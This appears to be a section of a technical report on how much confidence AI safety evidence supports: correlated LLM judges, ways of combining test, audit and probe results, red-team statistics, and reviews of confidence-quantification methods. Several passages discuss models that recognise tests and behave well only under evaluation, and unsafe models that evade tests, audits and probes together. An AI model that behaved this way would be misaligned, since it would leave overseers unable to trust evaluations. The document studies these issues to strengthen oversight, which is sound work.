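Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues used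 some of the models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

An auditor may therefore be too lenient towards models that resemble it. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

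(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after they controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the sibling had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) likewise found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

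Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to several panels.

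| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

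Kohli asked nine judges to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were therefore about 10 to 1 instead of nearly 10,000 to 1. People disagreed about some of the sentences too, but the difficulty of the items explained only 7 per cent of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

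In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models used as judges chose the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. On a second dataset, built for safety training, the three judges averaged 71 per cent accuracy individually, but their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time.

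Mixing strong and weak judges did reduce the overlap in their errors. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Although the mixed panel was the most independent, it was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall while majority decisions get worse, if the errors are concentrated in a few judges.

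Judges built on different principles may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They gave three ordinary language models the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. Of the 252 verdicts, 96 per cent repeated Jev's answer, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Most of these items had also divided the human raters, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

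None of these studies asked judges to find covert misconduct, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. But given their results, a developer who claims that an audit is independent needs evidence beyond the fact that another company's model carried it out.

### Bounds when nobody has measured the dependence

The calculation with imprecise probabilities showed that unsafe models pass both A and B at most 20 per cent of the time, however the two results are related. This joint rate could be as low as zero. If ρ is the correlation between the two results among unsafe models, the joint rate is 0.06 + 0.183ρ. The table gives the resulting probability of S after the alarm (C), with a prior of 0.5. Two of its values of ρ are correlations measured between judges.

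| Dependence between A and B | Unsafe models that pass both | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe model passes both | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Every unsafe model that passes A also passes B | 0.20 | 0.67 |

With no knowledge of the dependence, S could therefore be between 0.67 and 1. The top of the range is of little practical use because it requires the audit to catch every unsafe model that the tests miss. Two clean results would then prove the model safe, and the alarm would have to be false. A developer might lower the joint rate below 0.06 by designing an audit to cover what the tests do not, but would need evidence that this had worked. Test recognition and shared blind spots both raise the joint rate. If the dependence can only be positive, S lies between 0.67 and 0.87.

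The lower end is what A and C would give without the audit. In general, when safe models always pass, several clean results together provide at least as much evidence of safety as the strongest of them alone. A developer can claim that much evidence without knowing anything about how the results depend on each other.

### Three sub-claims, seven answers

Dependence also matters higher up in a safety case, where sub-claims support a main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three sub-claims held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, c is the confidence in a sub-claim and d = 1 − c is the doubt.

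| How the sub-claims are related | Formula | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| All must hold, each building on the last | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | average of the three | 0.85 |
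| Each covers a separate part, of unequal size | weighted average | 0.865 |
| All address the same doubts, complete overlap | the largest of the three | 0.90 |
| All address the same doubts, independently | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |

The first formula is the most cautious. It assumes that the three sub-claims never fail together, so the doubt about the main claim is the sum of the doubts about each sub-claim. The second assumes that the sub-claims are independent and multiplies their probabilities.

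The third suits a sequence of steps. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from other researchers, developers promise to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. They must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case, and then remove the system, and each step matters only if the previous one succeeded. Confidence is 0.48 in the first step, 0.81 in the second if the first succeeds, and 0.56 in the third if the first two succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.22. For the three sub-claims in the table, Bloomfield and Rushby supplied conditional values of 0.89 and 0.95.

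The averages apply when an argument divides the problem into parts, such as separate hazards, and each sub-claim covers one part. Each weight is that part's share of the total risk, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The last two formulas are for different kinds of evidence about the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, supported by testing and by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If each method removes doubts independently of the others, the total remaining doubt is the product of the doubts each method leaves. If the strongest method rules out everything the weaker ones could, the weaker ones add nothing.

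The spread from 0.55 to 0.997 is mostly due to the different roles of the sub-claims. If all three must hold, the confidence lies between 0.55 and 0.80, the lowest of the three individual confidences, however the sub-claims depend on each other. If any one of them is enough, it lies between 0.90 and 1. An assessor should therefore establish the role of each sub-claim before considering how they are correlated.

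A common cause of error makes sub-claims more likely to fail together. When all the sub-claims must hold, this concentrates the failures in fewer cases and can raise confidence from 0.612 to as much as 0.80. But when the sub-claims back one another up, it can lower confidence from 0.997 to 0.90. The second situation applies to A and B, since each supports S directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby record the assumption of independence as a separate claim and multiply the result by their confidence in it. This makes the assumption visible, but the resulting figure can be too low. With confidence of 0.95 from testing and 0.90 from static analysis, the formula for independent methods gives 0.995. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the methods are diverse and independent enough, multiplying gives about 0.895, which is less than testing provides alone. If the only doubt is about independence,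 the worst case is complete overlap, where testing still gives 0.95. Weighting independence by 0.9 and complete overlap by 0.1 gives about 0.99.

### The cautious rule

Because Dempster's rule assumes that sources fail independently, Thierry Denœux proposed a "cautious rule" in 2008 for sources whose evidence may overlap. It first breaks each source's evidence into simple pieces of support for particular claims. Where several sources support the same claim, it keeps only the strongest piece. It then combines the pieces that support different claims by multiplying weights, as Dempster's rule does.

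In the common example, A supports S with weight 0.8 and B supports it with 0.7, so the cautious rule keeps 0.8 and drops the audit. The alarm supports not-S with weight 0.6, and no other source does. Multiplying gives

for S: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
for not-S: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
uncommitted: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
contradiction: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Rescaling by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 gives S a belief of 0.62 and a plausibility of 0.77, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 under Dempster's rule. The ratio of the plausibility of S to that of not-S is 2 to 1, which gives S a probability of 0.67 with an even prior. So on this evidence the cautious rule reproduces the worst case for positive dependence.

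Combining a source with itself under the cautious rule changes nothing. If a developer accidentally entered the same audit twice, the rule would count it only once, unlike Dempster's rule. Adding a weaker source that agrees also leaves the result unchanged, whereas in subjective logic's averaging fusion it can lower confidence. However, the cautious rule also discards real corroboration, so even an audit that overlapped only slightly with the tests would add nothing. Nor does the rule correct for overlap between sources on opposite sides, because it treats the support for S and the support for not-S as distinct.

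### Where each method puts the dependence

| Method | Treatment of dependence | S if A and B are independent | S if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | modelled, as a node for the shared cause | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | chosen, through the combination rule | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| Subjective logic | chosen, through the fusion operator | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Imprecise probabilities, with the prior fixed at 0.5 | bounded | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
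| Baconian confidence | listed as a doubt | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The network is the only one of the five that naturally represents partial overlap, because the assessor enters how often the shared cause occurs. This helps only if someone has a reasonable estimate of that frequency. Choosing a rule needs no estimate, but the rules mostly assume either full overlap or none, and a reader who sees 0.77 or 0.65 must also know which rule produced it. Bounds require neither an estimate nor a choice of rule, so they seem the most honest option for a developer who suspects a common cause but hasn't measured it.

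The Baconian grade stays the same because the list already includes test recognition and the auditor's blind spots as open doubts. Test recognition counts as one doubt although it undermines two sources. The measurements of test recognition and of correlated judges give a developer good reason to keep both doubts open and indicate what kind of evidence could close them.

### Whether the probe is independent of the tests and the audit

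In the common example, C is independent of A and B given S by construction. A safe model always passes A and B, and an unsafe model always sets off the probe, so C cannot vary together with A or B in either case. Real probes miss some unsafe models, so their results may or may not be independent of A and B given S.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured test recognition in open models in six ways and found that the results were barely correlated. How well a model recognised tests, as judged by its behaviour, was only weakly linked to how clearly its internal activity represented them. This gives some hope that a probe might pick up something that behaviour does not show. But weak links between measures of test recognition do not establish that a probe for covert aims and a behavioural test miss different models.

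The probe might also be detecting the wrong thing. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a pattern which researchers extract as a sign of test recognition may overlap with patterns that directly drive safety behaviour, such as refusal. A probe for covert aims could similarly respond to test recognition. If it responded to nothing else, its alarm would show that the model could recognise tests but would not be evidence of bad aims. In the network with test recognition, the clean results would then provide no evidence about S, and the probability of S would return to its prior of 0.5. Treating the alarm as independent evidence against S gives 0.72 instead.

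A more troubling possibility is that the same unsafe models evade every check. Suppose the probe catches only 80 per cent of unsafe models, and the 15 per cent that recognise tests are all among those it misses. Suppose also that the probe had raised no alarm after the clean tests and audit brought S to 0.86. If the probe's misses were unrelated to test recognition, S would rise to 0.95. With shared evasion, S would fall to 0.80, because the probe gives false alarms on 40 per cent of safe models but never flags an unsafe model that recognises tests.

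A developer might train some models to work covertly against it. To learn whether the same models evade all three checks, it would need to record how many of the models that passed both the tests and the audit also escaped the probe.

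## What clean test results show when little else is known

Even when trials are independent, a clean record reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a model never fails in 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If the developer knows nothing else about how often the model fails, four standard methods give these results.

| Method | Result after 520 clean trials | What the result describes |
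|---|---|---|
| Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior | 0.19% | the chance that the next trial fails |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, weight 2 | 0 to 0.38% | a range for the same chance |
| Subjective logic, prior weight 2 | belief 0.996, uncertainty 0.004 | an opinion that the next trial will be clean |
| Classical 95% upper bound | 0.57% | a cautious limit on the long-run failure rate |

The first three rows use the same calculation. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials, one clean and one failed. The chance that the next trial fails is then 1/522. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with a weight of 2 also adds two imaginary trials, but does not specify their outcomes, so the chance of failure ranges from 0 if both were clean to 2/522 if both failed. In subjective logic, the uncertainty is the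 same 2/522, and a base rate of 0.5 assigns half of it to failure, which again gives 1/522.

The classical upper bound is 0.57 per cent because a model with that failure rate or higher would pass all 520 trials at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.57 per cent, although a Bayesian with a uniform prior would agree with that statement. The Bayesian figure of 0.19 per cent is lower because it is an average, while 0.57 per cent is a cautious limit. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, halves the average to 0.10 per cent.

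All these percentages are for a single trial, which is why they look small. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that someone who has seen n hours without a failure, and knows nothing else, should put the probability of another n failure-free hours at only about 50 per cent. The uniform prior also gives about 50 per cent for another 520 trials without a failure, and the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range from 25 to 100 per cent.

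Every method in the table assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure, that the trials are independent, and that the grader detects every failure.

### Why rare failures need so many trials

A developer often wants to know whether a model fails at an acceptable rate or a higher one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well a clean result distinguishes the two. Suppose the higher rate is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000. For 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

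[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77

A model with the higher failure rate would pass all 520 trials 59 per cent of the time. Such a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so an assessor who began with even odds would raise the probability of the lower rate from 0.50 to only 0.56.

The table shows how many clean trials a developer needs to distinguish other failure rates from rates half as high.

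| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Multiply those odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply those odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Give a model with the higher rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

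Testing for failures that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Even 100,000 clean trials could not double the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 72,000. For failures this rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Kaur was also arguing against people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. When the choice is between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean trials raise the odds of the lower rate almost 14-fold. Kaur adds that the clean result is then stronger evidence than a single failure would be. But a single failure would also favour the lower rate, by nearly 7 to 1, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 trials. If the lower rate is half the higher,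 one failure in 520 trials counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375.

A failure that others can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

### Success on safe models matters too

Kaur's formula also covers red-teaming, in which people or other models search for ways to make a model misbehave. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

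Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would when the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure is no evidence at all. With success rates of 90 and 85 per cent, five failed campaigns together favour safety by 7.6 to 1, less than a single failure of the first kind of campaign. (Kaur chose these rates for illustration.)

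A developer that reports only how often its attacks succeed therefore leaves out half of what a reader needs. To measure q₁, the developer can run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

The developer also has to count campaigns correctly. If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answer, that counts as one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different expert or a new random seed, and use nothing from the first.

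### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Kaur corrects for this by converting each group of related prompts into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the same formula as for a panel of judges. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 between results within a group, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent trials.

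Putting 153 into the classical formula would raise the upper bound from 0.57 to 1.9 per cent. But Kaur warns against this shortcut, because the correction was designed for estimating variance, and recommends modelling the groups directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.2 per cent with the same group size and correlation. The shortcut is therefore too pessimistic here, but the original bound was about half what it should have been.

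Kaur found an example of the problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users.

Extra trials may add nothing if one strategy governs all the model's answers. Suppose a model decides it is being tested and behaves well throughout. Every result then depends on that one decision, so the whole set of answers can't provide more evidence than learning the strategy itself would. Kaur bases this limit on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. An example is the cap of 6.7 on the likelihood ratio in the Bayesian network with test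 recognition.

### Starting from ignorance

The result from a uniform prior depends on how the assessor lists the possible outcomes, even though the prior looks neutral. With two outcomes, clean and failed, 520 clean trials gave a 0.19 per cent chance of failure on the next. Suppose another assessor with the same evidence lists nine kinds of failure and treats all ten outcomes alike. The chance that the next trial fails in some way is then 9/530, or 1.7 per cent.

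*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) sets out two requirements for representing ignorance. The assessor should not favour any outcome over another, and the probability of an event should not change when someone divides the possibilities more finely. Walley proved that the only way to satisfy both is to give every uncertain event a probability range from 0 to 1.

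An assessor who allows every possible prior can never narrow that range. One of those priors assigns probability 1 to the model failing 99 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 1, so after 520 clean trials this prior still gives the next one a 99 per cent chance of failing. Other priors do the same with 99.9 per cent and with rates even closer to 100.

The imprecise Dirichlet model excludes such stubborn priors. It initially lets the chance of an outcome range from 0 to 1, but each of its priors counts for only s imaginary trials, where s is the weight, so real trials soon outweigh the prior. If an outcome has occurred n times in N trials, the chance that it occurs next ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). Chel Hee Lee's notes for the R package imprecise101 work through Walley's example, in which someone draws a marble from a bag six times and gets red once.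 With a weight of 2, the chance that the next marble is red ranges from 0.125 to 0.375, and calculating this range doesn't require knowing how many colours are in the bag.

This method requires an assumption about how fast to learn, which is set by the weight. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, make the weight easier to choose by interpreting it as the number of single-component failures that would halve the assessor's upper probability of several components failing together. For the 520 trials, it is the number of clean results that would halve the upper probability of failure. A weight of 2 means that two clean trials would reduce that probability from 100 to 50 per cent, which seems hasty for a safety assessment. After 520 clean trials, the upper probability would be 0.38 per cent with a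 weight of 2, 1.9 per cent with a weight of 10, and 16 per cent with a weight of 100.

Troffaes and colleagues found that a prior weight of 2 was much too low in their own example, a system with four redundant components. None of the 36 recorded failures had involved all four. The prior estimate of the share of failures that would involve all four was 0.005. A weight of 2 reduced this estimate to less than 0.0003, while a weight of 10 reduced it only to about 0.001. Troffaes and colleagues considered weights between 1 and 10 reasonable for such systems.

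The imprecise Dirichlet model has a more serious problem if the grader can miss a failure. Piatti and colleagues proved that a clean record then does not narrow the model's range at all, however small the chance of a miss. The model's set of priors includes some that put almost all their weight on failure rates near 100 per cent. A single clean result from a perfect grader would rule out a rate of 100 per cent, but an imperfect grader might have missed 520 failures in a row, and some prior in the set is extreme enough to make that the most likely explanation. If the grader misses one failure in a million, the range is therefore 0 to 100 per cent instead of 0 to 0.38 per cent. With a uniform prior, such a grader would barely change the result.

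AI models grade many AI safety tests, and they miss some failures. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians need to model weak beliefs with assumptions somewhat stronger than near-total ignorance. For example, an assessor could exclude the most extreme priors, but would then be claiming to know something about the AI system before testing it.

Each method gets away from ignorance by adding an assumption.

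| Method | How it gets away from ignorance | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian calculation | starts from one prior | one way of dividing up the possibilities |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | excludes stubborn priors | a learning speed and a perfect grader |
| Subjective logic | gives the prior a fixed weight | a learning speed and a base rate |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | starts with all weight uncommitted | reliabilities that the results do not change |
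| Classical bound | uses no prior | that a limit is useful without a probability |
| Baconian confidence | removes doubts instead of estimating a rate | a good list of doubts |

### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

An assessor may have some confidence in a system before testing it, but not enough evidence to justify a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied an early case of this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In conservative Bayesian inference, as the approach was later called, the assessor states only the part of their belief they can defend, then uses the prior consistent with it that gives the least favourable answer.

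Suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident, before any tests, that a model fails at most once in 10,000 trials. It wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that the worst prior for such a claim puts all its weight on two failure rates. After a clean record, the 0.8 sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that the belief allows. The other 0.2 sits just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are as rare, and so as hard to detect, as possible. After 520 clean trials, confidence in the claim is

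0.8 × 0.9999^520 / (0.8 × 0.9999^520 + 0.2 × 0.999^520) = 0.86

Any other prior that fits the developer's stated belief gives a confidence of at least 0.86. A uniform prior gives only 0.41, because it assigns almost no probability to such a low failure rate before testing. The method is conservative only relative to the belief the assessor supplies.

The developer would need about 1,700 clean trials to reach 95 per cent confidence, or about 5,700 if its initial confidence were 10 per cent. The classical method requires about 3,000. Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer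 than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10 per cent confident.

The developer in the small example could not claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 however many clean tests it ran, because its stated belief is compatible with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and does not support a lower one.

The worst prior also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For the chance that the next trial fails, the worst prior puts the 0.2 at about 1 in 450 instead of just above 1 in 1,000, which gives a 0.026 per cent chance of failure. Using a prior that is worst for another purpose would give 0.022 per cent, which is slightly too low. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always make the result too optimistic.

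Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for predictions about a whole run of future uses. They showed how much assuming an exact shape for the prior can reduce the number of clean uses an assessor needs. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses are enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. With the worst prior that matched those three probabilities, the requirement rose to 46,861 clean uses.

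A strong initial belief can also account for most of the confidence that remains after testing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the case of an engineer who is 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults. They say that after n clean hours, the engineer can expect about 10n more. After 520 clean trials, the worst prior consistent with the engineer's belief gives at least a 96 per cent chance that the next 5,200 will be clean, compared with 9 per cent under a uniform prior. But the engineer could have claimed 95 per cent before any testing, so the trials added just over one percentage point to the guarantee.

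A single failure would reduce that guarantee to zero, because it would show that the system has a fault, and the engineer has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor can avoid this only with evidence that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

Nobody can currently justify 95 per cent confidence that a large AI model will never fail. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing initial confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. An AI developer might have more confidence in a simple control that limits what a model can do than in the model itself. The developer would then have to make the claim about the model and the control together.

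### From test conditions to deployment

All these calculations describe the conditions in which the developer ran the trials. If a model's failures occur only with inputs that the tests leave out, Kaur points out, a clean record puts no upper limit on how often it will fail in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. (Most of the real requests were ordinary ones, so this does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.)

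An assessor can add a belief that connects the two settings. Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and will now operate in another. If the company is certain that the cars will be at least as safe in the second city, it can make the same safety claim there without further testing. If it is 99 per cent confident, it needs another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. If it is 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than it needed in the first city.

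The same calculation works for the small example. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that the model fails no more often in deployment than in tests. After 520 clean trials, the developer's confidence that the deployment failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 0.75, compared with 0.86 for test conditions. Confidence in the deployment rate rises to 0.82 after 2,000 clean trials but falls to 0.49 after 20,000.

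It falls because the remaining 10 per cent allows for a model that never fails in tests but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 times in use. Such a model is more likely to produce 20,000 clean trials than one that fails once in 10,000 times everywhere, which would be expected to fail about twice. A model that recognises tests, as recent ones often can, might behave this way.

The developer's 90 per cent has to come from evidence outside the tests, and none of the methods supplies that evidence. Monitored pilot use could provide some, as long as the monitor catches the failures that matter.

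## Evidence on whether numerical confidence can be trusted

A developer can put a judgement such as 90 per cent confidence into a formula and get a precise answer, but precision is not evidence that the answer is right. Safety engineers faced this problem before AI developers did, because researchers have been proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of these techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory, subjective logic or a closely related method, and one used weighted averages. None used imprecise probabilities or Baconian grades. The papers on eight of the techniques implied that the results should help someone decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

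Most of the papers supported their technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway point out that one such example can't show that a technique works in general, but that a single implausible answer is a reason to doubt it. They therefore tried to reproduce each example, then changed the evidence and looked for absurd results. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse of the technique.

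They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve proposed methods. They could not test the other three in the same way, because two of the papers gave no example complete enough to reproduce and the example in the third was too unclear to vary.

| Kind of method | Change to the evidence | Effect on confidence in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer masses, averaged over hazards | the proof for one of 21 hazards turns out to be worthless | support falls from 0.80 to 0.77 |
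| Subjective logic | a proof becomes stronger, but a test fails outright | belief falls from 0.94 to 0.90 |
| Bayesian network built from weighted averages | a critical airspeed sensor fails too often | "high" becomes "medium" |
| Bayesian network with a standard pattern | confidence in the hazard list falls from 85 to 0.1 per cent | falls from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent |
| Multiplication of beliefs | small doubts arise about 16 of 20 hazards | "very high" becomes "very low" |

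### Where the implausible results come from

The first row shows how averaging can hide a weak sub-claim. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of 21 hazards. For 20 of them, a formal proof provides support of 0.80. For the remaining hazard, suppose the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so that support for that hazard's sub-claim falls to 0.05. The average over all 21 barely changes, and the technique would still accept the argument. This failure comes from averaging the hazards, not from Dempster's rule.

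Multiplication gives a low result when one sub-claim is weak, but also when many sub-claims are each slightly doubtful. In the last row, the assessors are certain that engineers have dealt with four hazards, have very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The technique gives very low confidence in the system, the same grade as when one hazard has almost no evidence and the other 19 are certain. Graydon and Holloway consider this implausible, but it would be correct if "very high confidence" meant an independent probability of 0.8, since 13 such claims would all be true only about 5 per cent of the time. The problem may be that people who say "very high" mean something much closer to certainty.

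Averages also depend on how the assessor divides up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two sub-claims, one held with 95 per cent confidence and the other with 50, which average 72.5 per cent. If the assessor divides the first into ten sub-claims, each also at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence about the system.

Graydon and Holloway made an arithmetic error in their version of this counterexample. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one and reported that support for the system fell from 0.765 to 0.079, enough to make an acceptable argument unacceptable. But they divided the total by 21 when only three hazards remained. The correct average is 0.555, with 0.07 uncommitted rather than the reported 0.87. The technique's developers had rejected an argument when the uncommitted part was very large compared with the support. By that test,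 this argument is acceptable both before and after the merger. Even with the correct figures, though, merging the hazards lowers support by 0.21 for no good reason.

The counterexample about the hazard list affects Bayesian networks that apply one standard pattern to every step of an argument. In the original example, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and one node represents whether the list of hazards is complete. Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would still end up 86 per cent confident in the system. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lowered confidence in the list as 0.01 per cent, but the original figure is 0.1.)

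The fault comes from one probability table, in which an incomplete list of hazards can weaken the argument only if information about the missing hazards was obtainable, and then only 20 per cent of the time. The published results correspond to a 20 per cent chance that the information was obtainable, although the printed inputs give 85 per cent. With 85 per cent, confidence in the system would fall from 88 to 75 per cent, which is still far too high. A network whose table treated a complete list as essential would not have this fault.

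Another network, from a European project called SERENE, has one node for how often a system fails and another for how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. In one, the most severe failures are among the rarest, and in the other they are the most common. The second system has about a million times the expected harm of the first, but the network gives both the same result because it doesn't record which frequency goes with which severity.

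### An experiment with students and a survey of experts

Graydon and Holloway knew of only two attempts to test any of the techniques empirically. In one, Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year Master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on safety and security arguments. They divided the students into three groups, one for each of three rules for combining premises. Each student then rated the conclusions of five simple arguments whose premises already had ratings.

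When students rated the same conclusion twice, a student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the scale, depending on the rule and on what they were rating. The technique's ratings differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so it predicted a student's rating about as well as the student's own earlier rating did.

This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the technique's conversion between words and numbers. A fair test would have used new arguments or new students. The arguments also had no known right answers, so the experiment measured agreement with the students' intuitions, which may have been wrong. Graydon and Holloway add that experienced security professionals might have given different ratings.

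In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts, whom they had chosen personally or recruited through LinkedIn. Four of the experts strongly agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway warn that people in such surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. The experts also had no data on the technique's accuracy, so they could only guess.

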